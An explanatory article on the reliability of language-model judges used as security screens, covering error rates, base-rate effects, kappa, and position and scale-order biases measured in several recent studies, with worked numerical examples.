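# How reliable language-model judges are for security screening: order effects, structured scores and thresholds set on labelled data

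## What a screening model decides and how its errors are counted

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that answers a written prompt with more text. Most people know these models as chatbots. Since about 2023, developers have also used them as judges, which assess a piece of text from elsewhere that is included in the prompt. A judge works as a security screen when its assessment determines whether an action goes ahead, such as delivering an email or letting an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) carry out the step it has just proposed. The screen's final answer (allow, block, or escalate to a person) is called the verdict.

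Every such screen blocks some harmless things and lets some dangerous things through, and a single accuracy figure can hide both kinds of error.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of judges in security work, defines the judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the item or items under evaluation. C is the context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and perhaps a few worked examples. P is the model, and R is its output, which can be a number, a label, a ranking or an explanation. In practice, X and C go into one prompt along with the required answer format. A typical template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells the model to act as an expert evaluator, sets a scale of 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, has slots for a question and a response, and requires some reasoning followed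 by a whole number. The written criteria and the descriptions of the scores make up the rubric.

Judges get three kinds of task. The first is to compare two items and pick the better one. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* to find out which of two chatbots had answered a question better. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. The verdict can also depend on the order of the two answers, which is called position bias.

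The second task is to score one item against a rubric. This avoids comparing items in pairs, but Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes.

The third is to classify one item as safe or unsafe. Security screens mostly do this, because a suspicious message arrives alone, with no second message to compare it with. Scoring becomes classifying once someone picks a threshold, the score at or above which the screen blocks or escalates the item. The judge therefore has to return a structured score, an answer in a fixed form that a program can compare with the threshold.

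Al Masoud and colleagues list a fair number of security uses:

- CyberRAG sorts attacks on websites by type, such as malicious database commands hidden in a web form. The survey gives its classification accuracy as 94%.
- KLAGE monitors networks. Its model reads a graph of facts about the network and returns a threat label with an explanation.
- SocketAI looks for malicious packages in npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Conventional code analysis goes first and cuts the workload by 78%, and a language model then inspects what is left.
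- Other judges check the responses of chatbots for toxic content.

Several of these systems are pipelines in which the language model is only one part, so the 94% is for CyberRAG as a whole. According to the survey, the judge in production software is moving from offline evaluation to being "an inline decision-making authority". An inline judge's errors wrongly allow or block actions, rather than only distorting a statistic.

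### Four outcomes and five rates

Counting a screen's errors requires a labelled set, which is a set of examples whose correct answers someone has established independently of the judge being tested. Each example then falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and the screen's decision. "Positive" means that the screen raised an alarm.

| | Screen blocks | Screen allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Item is dangerous** | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a miss |
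| **Item is harmless** | false positive (FP), a false alarm | true negative (TN) |

The usual rates are all fractions of these cells, and most confusion about them comes from losing track of the denominator.

- Recall is the share of dangerous items that the screen blocks, TP / (TP + FN).
- The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the rest of that row, FN / (TP + FN), so it equals one minus recall.
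- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the screen blocks, FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of blocked items that are dangerous, TP / (TP + FP).
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are dangerous, (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN).

Each of the first three measures uses only one row of the table. Precision uses a column, which combines both rows, so it changes when the proportion of dangerous items changes, even if the screen behaves as before.

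The columns also show that a judge can be more reliable when it gives one verdict than when it gives the other. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study at Google in which a judge labelled 115 proposed software fixes as valid or invalid, using rubrics that human experts had refined. On the fixes where the human raters were unanimous, 80% of its "valid" labels and 94% of its "invalid" labels were correct. A team could reasonably let that judge reject fixes, but letting it accept them would be much riskier.

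### Moving the threshold

Take ten invented messages, four dangerous (D) and six harmless (H), to which a judge has given these danger scores:

0.95 D, 0.90 D, 0.80 H, 0.70 D, 0.60 H, 0.50 H, 0.40 D, 0.30 H, 0.20 H, 0.10 H

With the threshold above 0.95, the screen blocks nothing. Lowering it lets the screen catch more dangerous messages, but eventually the screen also blocks harmless ones.

| Threshold | Dangerous blocked (of 4) | Harmless blocked (of 6) | Recall | False positive rate |
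|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 0.40 | 4 | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.10 | 4 | 6 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, for every possible threshold. It runs from 0% on both axes, where the screen blocks nothing, to 100% on both, where it blocks everything.

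The area under that curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, the probability that a random dangerous item scores above a random harmless one. The four dangerous and six harmless messages form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The dangerous messages at 0.95 and 0.90 each outscore all six harmless ones, the one at 0.70 outscores five, and the one at 0.40 outscores three. The dangerous message therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

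AUROC is useful for comparing judges because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but for the same reason it can mislead anyone about to run a screen at one particular threshold. Suppose a second judge ranks one harmless message first, then all four dangerous ones, then the other five harmless ones. Each dangerous message outscores five harmless ones, so the judge again orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.83. But the first judge can catch half of the dangerous messages with no false alarms, while the second cannot catch any without one. The second judge is better for catching all four, with one false alarm against three. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, recommend measuring the area under the curve only up to the false positive rates that an operator could tolerate.

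### When dangerous items are rare

Suppose a screen handles 100,000 items and 100 of them are dangerous, an illustrative base rate of 0.1%. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| **Total** | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The screen raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. Precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%, so eleven blocks in every twelve hit something harmless. With base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f, the general formula is

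precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

and a few substitutions show where the trouble lies. Raising recall from 90% to a perfect 100% lifts precision only to about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth, 0.1%, lifts it to 47%. And if the developers had tested this same screen on a labelled set that was half dangerous and half harmless, they would have measured a precision of 99%. Nothing about the screen differs between the 99% and the 8%.

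Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper imagines a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each touch about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of around 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were assumptions, and an installation with more attacks or fewer records would have a higher share of real alarms. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, far above the rate in Axelsson's example, and that even 1 in 1,000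 was rare.

Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The screen in the table is right on 98,991 of 100,000 items, or 99.0%, but a screen that allows everything would be right on 99.9%. Arp and colleagues found a milder case of this problem with a detector for malicious Android apps, which they tested on 10,000 harmless apps and 1,000 malicious ones. When they replaced malware from Chinese app markets with malware from Google's store, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while recall fell from 96% to 85%.

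The "allowed" column is no more informative. In the example, 99.99% of allowed items are harmless, but this high figure mostly reflects the base rate, since 99.9% of all items were harmless before screening.

### Ranking chatbots and blocking actions

Much of the confidence in language-model judges comes from their record in comparing chatbots. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That is enough agreement for ranking chatbots, but the figure does not carry over directly to screening, where the model judges danger rather than preference. If a screen did misjudge one harmless item in five, it would block nearly 20,000 of the 99,900 in the example.

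A ranking of chatbots can be correct even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, because it averages over them. Suppose one chatbot always gives the better answer, and a judge picks it only 65% of the time, with independent errors. After 100 comparisons, the better chatbot will be ahead with a probability above 99%, even though about 35 of the verdicts were wrong. A security screen acts on each verdict separately, so if it lets a malicious email through, correct verdicts on later emails don't undo the error.

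Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared language-model judges with human voters on both single comparisons and overall rankings. Five judges re-judged 4,000 chatbot comparisons, each of which had one vote from one user, and the study then ranked the nine chatbots involved. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the chatbots almost as the voters had, with only two of the 36 possible pairs in a different order, but agreed with the voters rather poorly on single comparisons. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, were 0.27 and 0.30. Some of that disagreement must be noise in the votes, since each comparison had only one. Averaging over many comparisons does not correct a judge's systematic errors, however. GPT-6 Luna did badly on both measures, with a kappa of 0.05 and a ranking only loosely related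 to the human one.

A high ranking correlation can also make a judge look better than it is. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, point out that simply adding more systems of widely different quality raises the correlation, even if the judge cannot separate the best few. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), a study of judges on mathematics problems, found them more dependable for choosing between models than for assessing single answers, and advised against relying fully on individual judgments in fields such as law and health care. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, makes a point that also applies to screens. Validation covers the whole instrument, meaning the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (how the program picks the model's words) and threshold, and a good correlation at the level of systems does not validate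 a new threshold.

A comparison of chatbots usually treats a wrong vote for A and a wrong vote for B as equally bad, but a screen's two errors can differ enormously in the harm they do. A false alarm may take up a few minutes of someone's time, while a miss may lead to the loss of a company's customer database. In the example, the screen prevents 90 misses but raises 999 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a miss does more than about eleven times as much harm as a false alarm (leaving aside the cost of running it). Many attacks would easily do that much harm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), on detecting malicious commands, similarly argues that it is better to accept extra false alarms and have analysts sift them than to miss real attacks.

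That works as long as there are analysts and they keep paying attention. At five minutes each, 1,089 alarms take about 90 hours to review. In the 2000 journal version of *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. At a precision of 8%, 92% of alarms are false. That may still be acceptable if a block only sends the item to a second, slower automatic check, which would run roughly twelve times for each dangerous item caught. But if the verdict stops an agent mid-task and nobody is there to overrule it, nearly all of the interruptions are mistakes.

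## How answer order changed the verdicts of 21 judges

A team with 1,089 alarms and time to read 200 of them has to decide which to open first. It can show a judge two alarms at a time, ask which is more urgent, and rank them all from the answers. A judge might also choose between two proposed fixes for a vulnerability, pick the less risky of two plans that an agent has drafted, or decide which of two chatbots handles harmful requests better. In each case one item has to come first in the prompt, so position bias can affect the result.

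When a screen covers one item at a time, there is no pair to swap, although the order of the scores on a rating scale can still sway the judge. Swapping is still a useful test of a judge because nobody has to label which alert was more urgent. The two alerts are the same in both orders, so if the winner changes, something irrelevant decided at least one of the verdicts.

### Swapping the answers

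Zheng and colleagues put each pair of chatbot answers to the judge twice, once in each order, and recorded a tie if the winner changed. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, took over that rule and looked more closely at the changed verdicts. They tested 15 judges on MT-Bench, which is Zheng and colleagues' set of questions for chatbots, and on DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. They used three measures:

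- Repetition stability is how often the judge gives its most common answer when it gets exactly the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders. With two answers, it is one minus the flip rate.
- Preference fairness gives the direction of the lean. It runs from −1, where the first answer always wins, to 1, where the second always wins.

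The first measure is used to rule out chance, which can't explain Claude 3 Haiku's results. The model gave its usual answer to a repeated DevBench prompt 90% of the time, but it chose the same solution in both orders for only 23% of pairs. Its fairness score was 0.75, which means it strongly favoured whichever solution came second.

A judge's lean can also change with the task. GPT-4 was about equally consistent on the two benchmarks (82% and 83%), but it leaned very slightly towards the second answer on MT-Bench and somewhat towards the first on DevBench. An operator therefore can't measure a judge's lean on one kind of text and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

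Shi and colleagues also tested lists of three answers, putting each answer in each position once. GPT-4o picked the same winner every time for 68% of the lists, compared with 76% of the pairs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's figure fell from 70% for pairs to 34% for lists. Some drop is inevitable because three verdicts have to agree instead of two. Still, anyone who plans to paste a dozen alerts into one prompt and ask for the worst should probably first test whether the order of the alerts changes the answer.

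Shi and colleagues' best-known finding is that order matters more when the two answers are closer in quality. This makes sense, because when two alerts are equally urgent, little besides order can decide the verdict. But the measurement is weaker than it looks, because they calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts, as the distance of a model's win rate from 50%, and counted each verdict that changed with the order as half a win. If half of a model's verdicts change, its gap can't exceed 25 percentage points, however good or bad its answers are. Part of the link between small gaps and frequent changes is therefore arithmetic, and quality ratings from people would be needed to show how much is not.

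### The 21-judge audit

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran a much larger test in March and April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, none of which is a security dataset. They used 2,391 comparisons with human preferences from MT-Bench, 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer from RewardBench, and 350 harder items from JudgeBench, in areas such as mathematics and coding, whose labels record which answer is correct.

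The audit had three parts. One compared a single verdict per item with the human label. Another repeated each judgment three to five times in both orders, for 17 of the judges, with the temperature (the setting for randomness) at 0. The last part measured position bias on MT-Bench as

position bias = |P(A) − 0.5|

where P(A) is the share of verdicts that go to the answer shown first, counted over both orders. Each answer stands first exactly half the time, so a judge that ignores order gives 0.5 and has a bias of 0. A judge that always picks the first answer has a bias of 0.5, and so does one that always picks the second, because the measure drops the direction.

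The table lists nine of the 21 judges. Repeatability is Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score that corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when all repeated runs agree.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Repeatability, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |
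| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 0.917 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 0.935 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |

A judge's maker is a poor guide to its bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest bias of all 21 judges, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash has the second highest. Norman and colleagues had predicted that three models built to reason at length before answering would all score below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored well above 0.05. However, the audit turned off or reduced the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so it doesn't show how they perform with reasoning on.

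On the harder benchmark, the average flip rate rose from 9.9% to 17.3%, but the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to about 2% each.

The last column is the reason for the paper's title. Qwen 3 8B repeats itself almost perfectly and has the worst position bias in the study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash comes second on both counts. There is nothing contradictory in this. A judge that answered "the first one" to every question would agree with itself every time. Repeating a test tells a security team that the screen will make the same mistakes tomorrow, which is worth knowing, but it doesn't tell them how many mistakes there are. (Nor does high repeatability point to bias. Eight judges scored above 0.95, and six of them had a bias below 0.10.)

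The audit also checked for verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (less than 0.011 for every judge) between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. They contrast this with the sizeable length effects in studies from 2023, and warn that they used only one rubric. The correlation also doesn't control for quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench tend to be better, a fair judge should show a positive correlation, and a value near zero could hide a bias against longer answers.

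### How a bias of zero can hide flips

Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same position bias, 0.004, but Kimi changes its verdict two and a half times as often when the answers are swapped. The bias is an average over many pairs, so errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of alerts in both orders, giving 200 verdicts. In 80 pairs it picks the same alert both times, so each position gets one verdict per pair. In 10 pairs it picks the first alert both times, and in the other 10 it picks the second alert both times. The first position therefore gets 80 + 20 = 100 of the 200 verdicts. P(A) is exactly 0.5 and the bias is 0, yet swapping the order changed the verdict in 20 of the 100 pairs.

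In general, if f₁ is the share of pairs in which the first position wins both times and f₂ the share in which the second does, then with forced choices

flip rate = f₁ + f₂

position bias = |f₁ − f₂| / 2

Bias may be the more useful measure for ranking chatbots, since flips in opposite directions partly average out, but the flip rate matters more when deciding which of two patches goes live. Some flips come from instability rather than order, so it helps to compare the flip rate with how often verdicts change when the same prompt is run twice. MiniMax M2.7, which has many flips and little bias, is also the least repeatable judge in the audit.

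Some of the published figures don't fit the two formulas, which imply that the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. Qwen 3 8B's flip rate on MT-Bench is 18.9%, so its bias should be at most 0.095, but the audit reports 0.192. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also exceed the limit. MT-Bench allows ties, which might explain the mismatch if they count in the total but not as a win for either side, or the audit may have used different scales for its two measures. Until the data are released, it seems safer to use the bias column for comparing judges than to conclude that Qwen 3 8B picks the first answer 69% of the time.

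### Agreement, chance and the missing ties

The audit's other main result concerns agreement with human labels. Raw agreement is accuracy under another name, so if 1% of messages are dangerous, a screen that always allows agrees with 99% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the verdicts and labels were independent but kept their own proportions. The verdict is "allow" in 100% of cases and the label is "allow" in 99%, so p_e = 1.00 × 0.99 + 0.00 × 0.01 = 0.99. The observed agreement is also 0.99, so the numerator and kappa are both 0.

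Kappa is zero for a screen that flags nothing, but it also depends on the base rate. For the screen in the earlier example with 100,000 items, kappa is about 0.15. On a labelled set where half the items are dangerous, the same screen's kappa is 0.89. Kappa also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. It is useful for comparing judges on the same set of items, but it doesn't replace recall and the false positive rate.

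On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 84.9% of the human labels and had a kappa of 0.511, the best of the 21 judges. The gap between agreement and kappa was 34 points, and it reached 41 for other judges. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it.

The audit's raw agreement excludes items that people had called a tie, while its kappa appears to cover all three labels (first better, second better, tie). With the three labels used about equally often, chance agreement is about one third, which is also the figure the audit gives. Raw agreement of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77, far above the reported 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 needs agreement of only about 67%. So about half of the gap between raw agreement and kappa, the drop from 85% to 67%, seems to come from including the ties, and the correction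 for chance accounts for the rest. RewardBench, which has no ties, fits this reading. Its chance agreement is about one half, so the kappa formula predicts a gap of 4.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the audit found 5.9.

The missing ties were pairs in which people found neither answer clearly better, and the judges apparently did much worse on them. A labelled set of messages that leaves out everything the human reviewers found unclear will likewise make a screen look more accurate than it is.

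The standard program for loading RewardBench puts the correct answer first in every pair. With that order, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%, and kappa would be 0 for every judge because the labels never vary. Norman and colleagues shuffled the answers before testing, and kappa then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences move a judge many places. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas range from 0.27 to 0.88.

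From all this Norman and colleagues draw up a minimum test for any judge before deployment:

1. Report kappa next to raw agreement, and treat kappa as the main figure.
2. Run every pair in both orders and report |P(A) − 0.5|.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off, so that the program doesn't simply return a stored answer.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.
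5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This list omits the flip rate, which is how often a judge changes its verdict when the answer order changes. GPT-4o-mini passes the fifth step on MT-Bench, with a repeatability of 0.959 and a bias of 0.047, but it changes its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs when the order changes. Reporting the flip rate would require no extra judging, since the second step already produces the verdicts.

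### The same judge on news summaries

Claude Haiku 4.5 is mid-range in the audit, with a bias of 0.041 and flips on 12% of MT-Bench pairs. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for it. Three judges compared pairs of machine-written summaries of the same news article and said which was better, answering only A, B or C (for a tie). Order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 of the 1,000 pairs in the main experiments. In 794 of those 908, it chose the summary shown second in both orders, and in one it chose the summary shown first in both.

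GPT-4o-mini leaned the same way, choosing the second summary in both orders for 273 of its 329 order-affected pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 affected pairs and leaned much less strongly.

It isn't clear why Claude Haiku 4.5 did so badly. Summaries of the same article tend to be alike, so order can affect the verdict more, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash handled the same task. Requiring the judge to answer with only a letter may also have hurt, but neither study varied the task and the prompt separately. *DIAL*, by a third group (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), lists Claude Haiku 4.5 among the five order-sensitive judges in its tests, which included MT-Bench.

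A published bias figure therefore applies to a specific combination of model, task and prompt, and a team that wants to rank alerts has to measure its own. This takes little effort because the alerts don't need to be labelled. With 300 pairs of real alerts and a true flip rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of the true rate.

### Remedies and what they cost

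The easiest remedy is to randomize the order of each pair. Over thousands of comparisons, the advantage of position averages out, which may be enough for ranking chatbots. But order can still affect each individual verdict as much as before.

Running both orders and averaging does more. If p₁ is the probability that the judge gives to alert X when X stands first, and p₂ the probability it gives to X when X stands second, the combined score is

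p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

If a judge returns only a letter, p₁ and p₂ are each 0 or 1, so their average is 0, 0.5 or 1. An average of 0.5 is the case that Zheng and colleagues recorded as a tie. Using both orders doubles the number of calls, so a full ranking of 100 alerts takes 9,900 comparisons instead of 4,950.

In a queue of alerts, ties can be left unresolved. When the choice has consequences, it is sensible to send ties to a person, and the flip rate then determines how many pairs that person reviews. The reviewer would see 22 of every 1,000 pairs at Claude Opus 4.6's rate on JudgeBench and 367 at Qwen 3 8B's rate. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on news summaries, the reviewer would see nearly every pair.

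Reviewing ties also misses every pair that the judge gets wrong in both orders. GPT-5.4 disagreed with about 19% of the JudgeBench labels and flipped on 10.5% of pairs. A flipped pair is wrong in one of its two orders, so flips account for about 5 of those 19 percentage points. On the remaining pairs, about 13% of the total, GPT-5.4 apparently chose the wrong answer in both orders, so swapping the answers would not have flagged them.

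Cai and colleagues estimate the order effect and take it out. Their model works with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge prefers X to Y:

log-odds when X stands first = s_X − s_Y + b

log-odds when X stands second = s_X − s_Y − b

Each item has a score s, and each judge has one order effect b, which is positive if the judge favours the first position. Averaging the log-odds from the two orders gives s_X − s_Y, because b cancels. If a judge gives X a 90% chance when X stands first and 40% when it stands second, the log-odds are 2.20 and −0.41. Their average is 0.90, which corresponds to 71%, whereas averaging the probabilities directly gives 65%. The difference hardly matters for one pair, but it can matter for a ranking, because averaged probabilities generally don't fit any single set of scores.

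In the model, order also changes the chance of winning more for close pairs, so they should flip more. With b = 1 and two equal items, X has a 73% chance of winning when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. If X is better by 4 points of log-odds, those chances are 99% and 95%.

With this correction, most pairs need to be judged in only one order. A few pairs judged in both orders are enough to estimate b. So is a loop in which X comes before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, because adding the log-odds around the loop cancels the scores and leaves 3b. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from a different group of 21 judges, then discarded most of the swapped ones. With only 5% of pairs swapped, their corrected rankings barely got worse, while a simple pooled ranking got clearly worse. The correction also worked when they added eight artificial judges that responded only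 to position.

The method would have drawbacks in security work. The model uses one fixed b for each judge, but GPT-4's order preference changed direction between two benchmarks, so a team would want a separate estimate for each kind of item. Each score also needs several comparisons, which suits a ranking of 20 chatbots better than a stream of alerts that each appear once. Removing the order effect doesn't make a judge agree with people, and the method still needs some human comparisons for that.

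Zhang and colleagues use much the same algebra and add a probability for ties. They also prove that if the prompt forces a choice between A and B, the number of true ties can't be determined from any amount of data, which is a good argument for letting a judge answer "neither". Their method gives each pair an uncertainty score, which they suggest using to pick pairs for human review. On the summaries, human disagreement was about twice as high in the most uncertain fifth of pairs as in the least uncertain fifth, but it did not rise steadily across the three groups in between. They have not tested whether review guided by this score catches more errors.

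### Preferences that swapping cannot find

Swapping the order of the answers reveals only a judge's preference for a position. If a judge prefers an answer because of something in its text, it gives the same wrong verdict in both orders.

Self-preference is one of these. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that language models tend to score their own summaries higher than those written by others. If the same model drafts an agent's plans and then judges which is safer, this preference could bias its verdict. Running a second judge from another provider is a fairly cheap way to check.

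Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, put together a list of twelve biases and a test method called CALM. Broadly, the method changes something that shouldn't matter and looks at whether the verdict moves. Besides position, length and self-preference, the list covers:

- deference to authorities, such as an invented citation
- deference to a claimed majority
- distraction by irrelevant details
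- the tone of the text, which also affects safety judges that look at one item
- the identity of a group mentioned in the text
- the names of the models that wrote the answers
- overlooking faulty logic
- knowing that an answer is a revised version
- whether the judge reasons step by step before answering

For a security screen, fake citations, claimed consensus and distracting detail are more worrying than position. The operator chooses the order of the two items and can swap them. But an attacker can put any of the other three into a malicious message, and the operator has no version without them to compare.

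## How the order of a scoring scale changed single-item scores

A screen that judges one message at a time still picks its answer from a list in the prompt, such as the scores 1 to 5, each with a line of description, or the words "safe" and "unsafe". This is a multiple-choice question, so the options can be reordered even though there is no pair of messages to swap.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of the choices on a scoring scale affects the score. The six judges were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3 families. They graded chatbot answers from MT-Bench and the similar Vicuna-Bench, short stories from HANNA and news summaries from SummEval. The results show that the order of a scale can change a score. However, none of this was security data and no judge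 had to decide whether anything was dangerous, so the percentages don't estimate how large the effect would be in a security screen.

### Rotating a five-point scale

If a judge scores summaries on a scale listed from 1 to 5 and mostly gives 4s and 5s, the summaries may be good, or the judge may favour whichever scores are listed last. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Xu and colleagues separated the two explanations with a balanced permutation. They had each text judged ten times, with the five options in a different order each time. Five orders rotated the usual list (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1 and so on), and the other five rotated the reversed list (5-4-3-2-1, 4-3-2-1-5 and so on). Each score kept its number and description and appeared in each position exactly twice.

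If a summary deserves a 4, a judge that goes only by the descriptions picks the 4 all ten times. The 4 appears twice in each position, so each position gets two of the ten choices, or 20%. The same is true of a summary that deserves a 1, so the expected 20% doesn't depend on how good the summaries are.

On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the first option 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite bias, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to neutral, at 20.3% and 21.1%. With 16,000 judgments, even that small deviation is statistically significant, so the size of a bias matters more here than its significance. Gemma-3-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, the two strongly biased judges, each kept the same direction of bias on all four datasets. Gemma-3-12B chose the last option more often than the first on three datasets, and the first more often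 than the last on Vicuna-Bench.

If a screen lists danger scores from 1 to 5, a judge biased towards the last score listed would score messages too high and raise more false alarms. If the list ran from 5 to 1, it would score them too low and miss more attacks.

Rewording the prompt did not remove the position effect. Telling the judges to ignore the order of the options left it at 99% of its original size, and asking for a step-by-step check left it at 92%. Writing the options as prose instead of a list made it 21% larger. Adding a worked example for each end of the scale helped most, cutting the effect by about a third. Changing the temperature made almost no difference.

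### Two, three, five and nine points

To compare scales of different lengths, Xu and colleagues used Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (N(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of options, N is the number of judgments, and χ² is the sum of the squared differences between the observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. V is 0 if the judge chooses every position equally often and 1 if it always chooses the same position.

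| Scale | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.168 | 0.172 |
| 3 points | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| 5 points | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.069 | 0.114 |
| 9 points | 0.036 | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.065 | 0.158 | 0.220 |

For every judge except GPT-OSS-20B, the bias is lowest on three- or five-point scales and highest on two- or nine-point scales. The nine-point row covers only HANNA and SummEval, while the other rows average all four datasets. This difference doesn't explain the pattern, because in the published results for those two datasets alone, the same five judges still have a lower V at five points than at nine.

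The two-point row matters most for security, because many screens offer only "safe" and "unsafe". With two options, V is the difference between how often the model chose each position, so Gemma-3-27B, at 0.172, chose one position about 59% of the time and the other about 41%. A gap that large means the verdict changed with the order on at least 17% of the texts.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, seem to contradict this. They classified the sentiment of short texts with the labels in the usual order and then reversed, so that 1 stood for "very positive" instead of "very negative". For their baseline model, Qwen3-8B, merging five classes into three or two cut the share of answers that changed when the order was reversed by 16 to 17 percentage points.

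The difference may come from how the two studies handled texts in the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues removed the neutral texts for their two-class version. Xu and colleagues kept all their texts and shortened only the scale, so a mediocre summary had to get one of the two extreme scores. Their design is the better guide to a two-option screen, because a screen can't remove unclear messages from its traffic.

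Wang and colleagues also tested ten newer commercial and open models on 200 sentences from film reviews. Reversing the labels changed from 8.5% of answers for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. In a separate test with some randomness, repeating an unchanged prompt changed up to 16% of answers. For four of the ten models, the label effect did not clearly exceed this noise.

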